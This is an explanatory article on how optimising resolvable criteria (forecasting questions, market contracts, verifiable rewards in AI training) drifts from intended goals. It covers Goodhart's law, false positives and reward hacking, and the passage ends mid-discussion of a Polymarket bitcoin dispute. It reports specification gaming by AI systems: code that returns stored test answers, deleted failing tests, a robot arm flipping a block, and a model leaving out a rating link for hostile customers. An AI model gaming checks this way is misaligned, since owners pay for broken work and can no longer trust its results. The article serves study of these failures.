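# When optimising resolvable outcome criteria drifts away from the intended goal

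## What a resolvable criterion is and where it can part from the goal

A resolvable criterion is a written test of an outcome that a named procedure can settle, usually as yes or no. Examples include the resolution rules of a forecasting question, a contract clause that pays a builder a bonus for finishing by June, and the automatic checks a program must pass before release. Whoever writes such a test nearly always has a broader goal, and uses the test in its place because money, scores and rewards must depend on something definite. This substitution often does little harm, but it causes trouble when a person or an AI system works hard to satisfy the test itself.

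Suppose a company relies on a software library, which is code that other programs use for a job such as reading dates. The owner wants a library that works. She offers an agent, who might be a human contractor or an AI system, a reward if the library passes its test suite by Friday. The suite is a set of small programs that each run part of the library on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected answer.

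Suppose an owner's intended goal is a working library, and the owner turns it into the criterion "passes its test suite by Friday". The criterion specifies a resolution source, which is the publication, data feed or instrument that supplies the evidence. Here the source is the log from the test machine. A resolver (a person, a vote, a program or an AI model) then applies the criterion to the evidence. In this example, a short script that scans the log for failures is enough. The script's verdict is the resolution, which determines the agent's payoff.

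Let G = 1 if the library works and R = 1 if the criterion resolves as yes. The owner cares about G but pays based on R, so the agent's reward depends on G only to the extent that G affects R through the links between them. When R = 1 and G = 0, the result is a false positive, and the owner pays for a library that does not work. A false negative can also occur, because a good library can fail a badly written test.

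### Why people settle for a test

One reason to use a resolvable criterion is to prevent arguments about what a question meant. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers to ask what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Readers of a good question should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome meets its terms. The platform compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful forecasters reasonably interpret a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own.

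Vague terms also make a promise hard to enforce. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under 100 dollars. As the deadline approached, the parties found they had not defined "regularly" or "restaurant", and they had to bring in an arbiter.

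Resolvable criteria can also save human work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and look up the answers months later. An expert who resolved 100 of them by hand took 13 minutes each on average, a rate at which the full set would take about 325 hours. The saving is larger still in training AI models, because checking an answer is often much easier than demonstrating how to reach it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, bases its whole approach on this difference, letting the model find its own method and checking only the final answer.

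In the Metaculus example, somebody who was worried about the collapse of the United States now gets forecasts of a rating in an annual report. That may be a worthwhile substitution, but it leaves out part of what the person wanted to know.

### Three systems with the same chain

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event is resolved as having happened. If a contract pays one dollar on yes and nothing on no, and sells for 60 cents, a trader who thinks yes has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Purchases like hers push the price up, so people read the price as the crowd's probability of yes.

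The price of a prediction market contract estimates the probability that the contract will resolve as yes, which can differ from the probability that the event will happen. Gil recounts a Tradesports contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The launch happened, but the Department declined to confirm it, citing national security, and Tradesports resolved the contract as no. A trader who was certain of the launch but gave the confirmation a 40% chance should have paid at most 40 cents per dollar of payout.

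Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus ask people for probabilities directly and score them afterwards. The best-known score comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he worried that forecasters would find it easier to study the scoring system than the weather, and would end up "playing the system". For a yes-or-no question with forecast *f* and outcome *o* (1 for yes, 0 for no), the usual modern form of his score, averaged over *n* questions, is

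$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and Bosse and colleagues measured 0.134 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on their questions.

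The score's merit is that honesty pays. If a forecaster believes that yes has probability *p*, her expected score on one question is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and this is lowest when *f = p*. But *p* here is again the probability of the resolution. In the missile case the forecaster who is sure of the launch and doubtful of the Pentagon does best by writing 40%. Brier's method removes the incentive to misreport a belief, and it leaves the distance between the question and the goal exactly where it was. As Gil points out, who bears the cost of that distance depends on foresight. If forecasters see the divergence coming, the person who asked gets numbers about the wrong thing. If they do not, the forecasters lose, and he thinks this is mostly what happened with the missile.

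Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the same arrangement to the training of AI models. In reinforcement learning a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more. In RLVR the reward comes from an automatic check: a proof checker for mathematics, say, or a test suite for code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective as a loss to minimise, which amounts to maximising

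$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Here *y* is the model's output, *y\** is the reference that the check compares it with, and "verify" is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The second term penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The quality of the output affects the formula only through "verify".

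The same guide says the method's key advantage is that it has no learned reward model to fool. It gives the only failure mode as a solution that passes verification without being correct, for example by exploiting weak test cases. This classification is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance because that one failure mode includes every false positive.

| Link in the chain | Market contract | Forecasting question | RLVR on code |
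|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Know how likely a missile test is | Know how the US labour market will fare | A model that writes correct programs |
| Criterion | Missile leaves North Korean airspace by the date, with Pentagon confirmation | Unemployment stays above 5% through November 2021 | Code passes the tests |
| Resolution source | US Department of Defense | Published unemployment figures | Output of the test run |
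| Resolver | The exchange | Metaculus administrators | A program |
| Payoff | Fixed sum per contract | A score | A reward that adjusts the model |

### Four places where the chain can fail

R and G differ somewhat from the moment the owner writes her offer. Her suite might hold 400 tests, but the library will receive far more than 400 different inputs. Gil calls a question misaligned when its specification, however clear, fails to cover what the asker cares about. He also says that a proxy is fine as long as it tracks the real concern closely. Whether it continues to do so depends on what happens at four places.

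**The wording can be read in two ways.** "Its test suite" could mean the suite as it stood on Monday, when the owner made the offer, or as it stands on Friday. A test that the machine skipped may or may not count as passed. In each case both readings are reasonable, but the agent is paid under only one. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket had a similar dispute over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. The two readings often come from a mismatch between a question's title and its resolution conditions, so Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells authors to make the title match the conditions. Platforms also handle disputes differently. Metaculus keeps to a reasonable reading of the written text wherever it can, while the Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* treats the written criteria as the primary guide but also gives weight to the market's spirit and intent.

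**The agent can alter the event or its measurement.** The agent could delete the failing tests, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Either way, the log accurately records a pass. Gil quotes a trader's account of a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Under the rules, the count was the account's total at the end minus its total at the start, so deleting tweets lowered it. Somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a livestream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He did, and several people made over 10,000 dollars.

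**The resolver errs or is open to influence.** The owner's script might read last week's log by mistake, or the agent might persuade a human reviewer that the one failing test is broken. Mistakes are common enough to matter even when nobody is trying to mislead the resolver, as was the case when Bosse and colleagues compared their AI resolver with the expert on 100 questions. They found four errors: two wrong yes-or-no answers and two questions that the resolver should have cancelled.

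**The owner or platform annuls the case.** On Thursday the test machine breaks, or an outside service that half the tests depend on shuts down. The owner may then cancel the offer for everyone. An agent who has built a good library gets no reward, while one who expected to fail will welcome the cancellation. Metaculus calls a question "Ambiguous" when the state of the world is too unclear to resolve it, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. It scores neither. No owner can list every such event in advance, and economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract.

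### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. In his memoir, *Whither Now?*, the economist Charles Goodhart describes how he came to it at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he worked on a study that found a fairly stable relation between the quantity of money people in Britain wanted to hold and other variables, such as interest rates. The Bank used the result as one argument for dropping direct controls on lending, since interest rates alone seemed enough to control money growth. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure. Goodhart blames much of this on the change of policy, which led banks to compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it again. Critics blamed lax monetary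 policy, so the law's original example is open to dispute.

Goodhart was struck that such relations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. At a conference in Australia in 1975, he put this into what he calls "a jocular footnote", which said that when a government relies on an observed regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. She was reworking a phrase Keith Hoskin had used the year before.

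The social scientist Donald Campbell probably described this problem before Goodhart did. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) distinguishes their ideas. Campbell saw that people exploit the metrics by which others judge them, while Goodhart saw that an inference about a system breaks down when the rules change. Manheim's example involves a bit of both. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, announces marks for asking questions, and gets many questions that do nothing for learning. Similarly, a test suite's pass rate is decent evidence of a library's quality, but it stops being so once a reward depends on it.

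AI researchers met the problem in their own systems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small artificial environments for testing agents on several problems, including "reward gaming". Each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures the intended behaviour separately from the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of the term in its title, which is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When the specification is a reward, this is usually called reward hacking.

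Krakovna and colleagues collected around 60 examples of systems that met the specified objective without achieving the intended goal. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the block. The group blames the specification, not the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do.

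### Gaming, honest error and incapacity

A false positive does not prove gaming. The agent may have written the library in good faith and left a bug that no test reached. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. Read strictly, that definition would include such a bug, so the setup of an experiment matters a lot.

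One of their settings comes close to the library example. A model has three attempts at a programming problem, sees the expected and actual output of every test after each attempt, and may withdraw if it notices a mistake. The expected output of one test is wrong, so a submission that passes every test must reproduce the error, which is unlikely to happen through an honest slip. In another setting, a model works as a customer service agent and is told to send each customer a link for rating its performance. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measure how much more often the model leaves out the link with hostile customers than with friendly ones. Forgetfulness would affect both groups alike, so the difference is better evidence of gaming than any single omission.

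Incapacity usually looks different because the agent misses the criterion as well as the goal. In the example, the tests still fail on Friday and the owner doesn't pay. But incapacity can also hide a tendency to game the criterion, since exploiting a loophole takes some skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that models not yet trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings to be able to cheat. A low rate of gaming in a weak model may therefore mean only that the model never got far enough to find the loophole.

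## Why stronger optimisation can widen the gap

Optimisation here means selecting outcomes by how well they score on the criterion, such as by keeping the best of many attempts, raising the pass mark, or training a model for longer on the reward. Weak optimisation rarely finds outcomes that meet the criterion but miss the goal behind it. Stronger optimisation can widen the gap between score and goal while still bringing outcomes closer to the goal, so that the owner of the library gets less than the score suggests but more than she had. It can also stop progress towards the goal or reverse it. The result depends on the kind of error in the criterion.

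### Noise in the score

Suppose the owner gives each candidate library a score. Let V be the library's true quality and U = V + E its score, where E is error. The suite might, by luck, be full of inputs that this library handles well. Take V and E to be independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance. When the owner sees a score of u, she has no reason to credit V with more of it than E, because the two have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. Their expected values are therefore equal, and they add up to u, so

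$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

If the variances differ, V's expected share of the score is its share of the total variance, σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_E).

A library that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, so the gap between score and expected quality triples, as does expected quality itself. Measured in standard deviations of V, the best-scoring of 100 libraries has an expected quality of about 1.8, and the best-scoring of 10,000 about 2.7. If the owner could see V directly and select on it, those figures would be 2.5 and 3.9. Selecting on a noisy score therefore gains less quality than selecting on V, but selecting harder never lowers expected quality.

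*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this effect regressional Goodhart, one of four variants it distinguishes, and argues that no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest variant to correct because Bayes' rule provides the adjustment. In the equal-variance case, the owner can correct her expectations by halving the score, but she still overpays if her contract pays on the raw score.

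### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. For example, V could still be normal with a standard deviation of 1, while the chance that the error E exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. A library could score 10 with V = 5 and E = 5, but V reaches 5 only about three times in ten million, whereas E exceeds 10 once in a thousand. Nearly every library that scores above 10 therefore has ordinary quality and a very large error. The expected quality of libraries scoring above 10 is only about 0.3, and for those scoring above 100 it is about 0.03.

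Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that V and E are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that E has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense) which is heavier than V's by a sufficient margin. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+E \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

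A criterion of the form "scores at least t" is this kind of selection, and when t is high enough, it does not improve expected quality. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound as t rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between measure and goal changes among the top-scoring options as selection gets stricter. If the measure's errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative, so stricter selection does harm. They estimate roughly that, with thick-tailed errors and an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. With normal errors and the same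 overall correlation, their approximation puts the limit at around one in 50 billion. If the goal has the thicker tail, selection remains useful, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign Goodhart.

These results depend on the error being independent of quality. It isn't enough for the errors to have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues that meets both conditions, quality V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between -1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from libraries of middling quality, because only their scores can be raised by error, and expected quality falls back to zero.

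People who train language models often try to limit the effect of reward errors by penalising drift from a base model, as the β term does in the RLVR objective. The penalty measures drift by KL divergence, which increases by roughly p ln(p/q) when the probability of a rare event rises from q to p. If the base model's rewards have the 1/x³ tail, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds more than 1 to the average reward and about 0.014 to the divergence. With an e^(-x) tail, raising that chance to one in a thousand would add about 1 to the divergence. At higher thresholds, the heavy-tailed case needs even less divergence for the same gain in average reward. Kwa and colleagues conclude that when the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, it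 barely changes under these policies.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The two open reward models that the group examined looked light-tailed, so heavy tails probably don't explain much of the reward hacking seen so far. A bounded reward removes the heavy-tail problem. The usual pass-or-fail reward in RLVR is bounded, so the problem there is false positives, where a wrong output passes.

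### False positives and hard tasks

Suppose a share p of attempts is right, and the checker accepts all of these along with a share f of the wrong ones. Take 10,000 attempts with p = 0.01 and f = 0.05. The checker accepts the 100 right attempts and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 100 of the 595 passes, or 17%, are right. In general,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

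With p = 0.5 and the same checker, the figure is 95%.

A pass on a harder task is more likely to come from a loophole, because difficulty lowers p but does not necessarily lower f. A program that returns stored answers passes a test suite just as easily when the underlying problem is very hard. On an impossible task p is zero, so every pass is a false positive.

Extra attempts do not change this ratio. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for an agent that makes N independent attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the checker accepts right attempts at a rate τ, then each attempt passes with probability s = τp + f(1-p), and the chance of submitting a right answer is

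$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]$$

The term in brackets is the probability that anything passes. It approaches 1 as N grows, but the fraction in front doesn't change, so the product can never exceed that fraction. The results below use τ = 1, p = 0.01 and f = 0.05.

| Attempts | At least one is right | Agent submits a right answer | Agent submits a false positive | Nothing passes |
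|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |

The owner who allows 100 attempts is more likely to get a working library than the one who allows a single attempt, but she is also far more likely to pay for a broken one.

RLVR can reach the same ceiling in a different way. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the policy that maximises the RLVR objective multiplies the base probability of every passing output by the same factor, e^(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. Right answers and false positives therefore grow in proportion. As β shrinks towards zero, right answers rise from 1% of outputs towards 17%, and false positives from 5% towards 83%. A larger β limits both increases but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. This analysis treats each problem separately, whereas a real model applies what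 it learns on one problem to others. Training may therefore raise p through skill or f through a reusable trick, and experiments are needed to determine which.

In practice, the share of false positives among accepted answers does rise with the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, trace this to the mix of tasks. Models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, so the ones that remain are hard. Suppose each attempt has a probability p = 0.5 of being correct on half the tasks and p = 0.01 on the other half, a wrong answer passes with probability f = 0.05, and the agent stops at its first pass. Then 13% of the answers that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 82% of those that pass on the tenth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same pattern for mathematical problems and reports that human experts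 who rechecked accepted answers found more false positives where the model had needed more attempts.

A long search may therefore not be worth it even if computing is free. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The limit is so low because, at that penalty, an accepted answer needs an 80% chance of being right to break even. By the formula, this requires p to be at least one in six when f = 0.05.

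It is also doubtful that f stays fixed as models improve. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using a larger test suite to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early, weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are closer to being right. An f measured on an older model is therefore a poor estimate for a newer one. The stronger model's accepted answers can still be more reliable, because p rises too. For example, 97% of accepted answers are correct when p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, compared with 88% when p = 0.1 and f = 0.015.

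The gap stays small when f is far below p. At p = 0.01, accepted answers are 95% reliable only if the checker accepts no more than about one in 1,900 wrong attempts. Proof checkers for mathematics can manage this, since a proof that passes does establish the formal statement. A vote among several AI judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, though it cut that rate by a quarter on a set of graduate-level science questions.

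### What the criterion leaves out

A criterion can also measure some of what the owner wants accurately and ignore the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. The owner cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility rises continuously with each of them. A resource constraint limits how far the attributes can rise together, and each has a minimum value. The agent receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The agent moves the world gradually through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum or, if it has no maximum, grows without limit.

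They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the agent could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and moving the freed resources to a mentioned one, so the process would not have settled.

Their running example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. For illustration, suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, in that order, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 16. The system first uses up slack resources, then takes from diversity and well-being. If it keeps revenue equal to engagement and diversity equal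 to well-being, it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility peaks at 20. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. By then the proxy, revenue plus engagement, has risen from 4 to 14.1, while true utility has fallen from its peak to 14.1.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the feasible states that give at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a big enough move in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad. In addition, some unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. Optimising any fixed proxy then eventually drags utility down to u or below, however low the owner sets u. The first condition holds if:

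- each attribute yields less and less utility for the resources it uses, with the return falling to zero;
- utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

These are standard economic assumptions, but the low floor matters a great deal. If the library turns out to be unreadable and insecure, the owner can limit her loss by throwing it away, but she would have no such protection if the agent controlled something she could not replace. In the model, the agent also pursues the proxy to the end, whereas a yes-or-no criterion gives no further reward once the agent has passed. In the recommender example, the best possible outcome can still meet a pass mark of 10 on revenue plus engagement, but a pass mark of 14 leaves so little for the other two attributes that total utility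 cannot exceed its starting value of 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find two ways to keep the gap small. If the agent can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. The agent's owner can also keep updating the proxy to name the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use, as long as the agent doesn't waste resources or move too far between updates. Another option is to limit the agent's power. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result it calls Goldilocks' law. If a proxy conveys only limited information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe, but some such proxy improves on the present if the agent is constrained tightly enough.

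Adding a reward for intermediate steps to a criterion can draw the agent away from the final goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent receives a reward of M for reaching the goal, then must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the designer also gives it M/20 for each moment it spends in a useful intermediate state on the way. If each cycle from one attempt to the next takes much longer than 20 moments, the agent gets more reward on average by staying in the intermediate state permanently.

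### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

An owner might want a guarantee that no improvement on the proxy can ever make the true outcome worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when she can have one. A policy is a rule for how the agent acts, and J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected total rewards of policy π under two reward functions. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

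$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, the two rewards strictly disagree about some pair of policies. Ties do no harm.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If it assigns value only to the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Slightly wrong weights are sometimes harmless. A proxy that assigns 1 to each room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) still scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

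The safe cases depend on the robot not choosing at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and randomly cleans the attic nine times in ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 in true value. Cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the true value to 1, so a higher proxy score no longer guarantees a true value at least as high.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies has any volume, two rewards are unhackable, meaning that raising one never lowers the other, only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently, there is a direction in which one rises and the other falls, and a set with volume leaves the agent room to take a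 small step that way. The result still holds when the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also have volume. With a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

A single reachable false positive is enough for a pass-or-fail criterion to favour a policy that achieves nothing. A policy that always produces that false positive passes every time, so it ranks above one that does the job properly nine times in ten and fails the test otherwise.

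The definition is very demanding, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats both directions of disagreement alike, so a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because solving climate change would score badly on it. A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It takes a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as the less strict of the two. By this standard, the RLVR calculation above involves no hacking, because right answers rose from 1% to 17%. Many owners would find that hard to accept, since false positives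 rose from 5% to 83%.

Correlation under the base policy gives little protection by itself. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Under the base policy, proxy and quality have a correlation of 0.88 and average quality is 0.74. Mild optimisation, which selects the output with the highest proxy reward out of five samples, favours the first output and raises average quality to 0.84. Stronger optimisation, with 100 samples, lowers it to 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that the samples include the third output, which is so rare that it barely affects the correlation. One response is to train against many proxies together, as *Robust Optimization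 for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does with the whole set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

Reward errors too small to cause hacking can still interfere with training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad output whose reward is above the model's current average but below the best output's. Partial credit for passing most of a test suite could have this effect.

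### The other variants of Goodhart's law

The three-output example fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches cases where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the relation was an approximation that was accurate only for ordinary cases. Sometimes the relation itself changes beyond some point. The measurement may go wrong, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, or the underlying process may change, as the link between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

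Causal Goodhart arises when somebody acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who changes students' marks raises the measure without improving their learning. This can happen even when the original relation was understood correctly. For example, building many windmills in a place chosen for its wind can slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests a case from language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

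Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. The match between these variants and the mathematical models is loose.

| Model | Main assumptions | Gap stays small when | Closest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | Error is independent of quality | Error varies much less than quality | Regressional |
| Heavy-tailed error | Error is independent, with a heavier tail than quality | Selection is mild | Regressional in form, extremal in effect |
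| False positives | Attempts are independent, with fixed p and f | f is far below p | Regressional if accidental, adversarial if the agent looks for them |
| Omitted attributes | Limited resources, diminishing returns, a low floor | The agent leaves other attributes alone, or the owner keeps updating the proxy | Extremal |
| Hackable rewards | The agent maximises expected reward | The agent has few policies to choose from | Any |

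An adversary can exploit ordinary noise in a measure. In a model from Manheim and Garrabrant, the owner's measure is her goal plus an error X, and the agent knows this before she selects. It keeps only the options for which its own goal multiplied by X is large. Suppose a contractor wants to sell paid support and knows that the suite overweights date formats. He could draft many libraries and submit only those that do well on date formats and need his support. The owner picks the highest scorer, which favours a large X, and among the submitted libraries a large X goes with dependence on his support. Her selection now serves his goal, though X and that dependence were unrelated across all the libraries he drafted.

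The formulas for noise and false positives treat the error distribution and f as fixed, so they cannot predict what happens once an agent starts to change them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly notes that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that its fitted curves may not hold for models that can.

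## When the wording allows two readings

The formulas for noise and false positives assume that everyone agrees which outcomes the criterion accepts. When people disagree, who gets paid can depend on a few words. Polymarket traders have had two especially large disputes of this kind, one in 2025 over Zelensky's suit and one in 2026 over whether a company had sold bitcoin in time.

### Zelensky's jacket

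Zelensky wore military clothing even at formal events, in solidarity with Ukrainian soldiers. In February 2025 a television correspondent at the White House chided him for not wearing a suit, and people began to bet on when he would. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a Polymarket question on whether he would appear publicly in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025.

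On June 24 Zelenskyy arrived at a NATO summit in The Hague in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers. According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, most outlets covering the event called this a suit, and traders who had bet that he would wear one relied on those reports. One of them was a member of the community around UMA, a protocol whose token holders vote on disputed Polymarket outcomes. He argued that the outcome depended under the criteria on whether the media believed it was a suit, so a voter's own opinion of the outfit was irrelevant.

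Traders on the other side pointed to the missing tie and the unusual cut of the jacket. Their best argument was that Zelensky had worn a similar outfit in May, and UMA's voters had decided in an earlier market that it was not a suit. Anyone who knew of that ruling could reasonably expect the same answer again. A menswear expert quoted in The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* thought the outfit met "the technical definition", but that "most people would not think of that as a suit".

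Traders challenged an initial yes, and after nine days of disputes the final answer was no. The Defiant reported that people had by then traded 242 million dollars on the question, more than 57% of it in the last six days, after the market should have settled. Nobody at that stage doubted what Zelensky had worn, so roughly 138 million dollars of trading was a bet on how the voters would read one word. The losses were smaller than the trading volume, which counts a contract every time it changes hands.

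### Strategy's 32 bitcoin

Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, buys bitcoin and until 2026 had rarely sold any. Polymarket ran contracts on whether it would sell some by various dates. Each resolved as yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 pm Eastern time on the date in the title, and otherwise as no. The primary resolution source was information from the company and on-chain data (the public record of bitcoin transfers), but a consensus of credible reporting could also count. These terms are from Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?*, a copy of the contract that predates the dispute.

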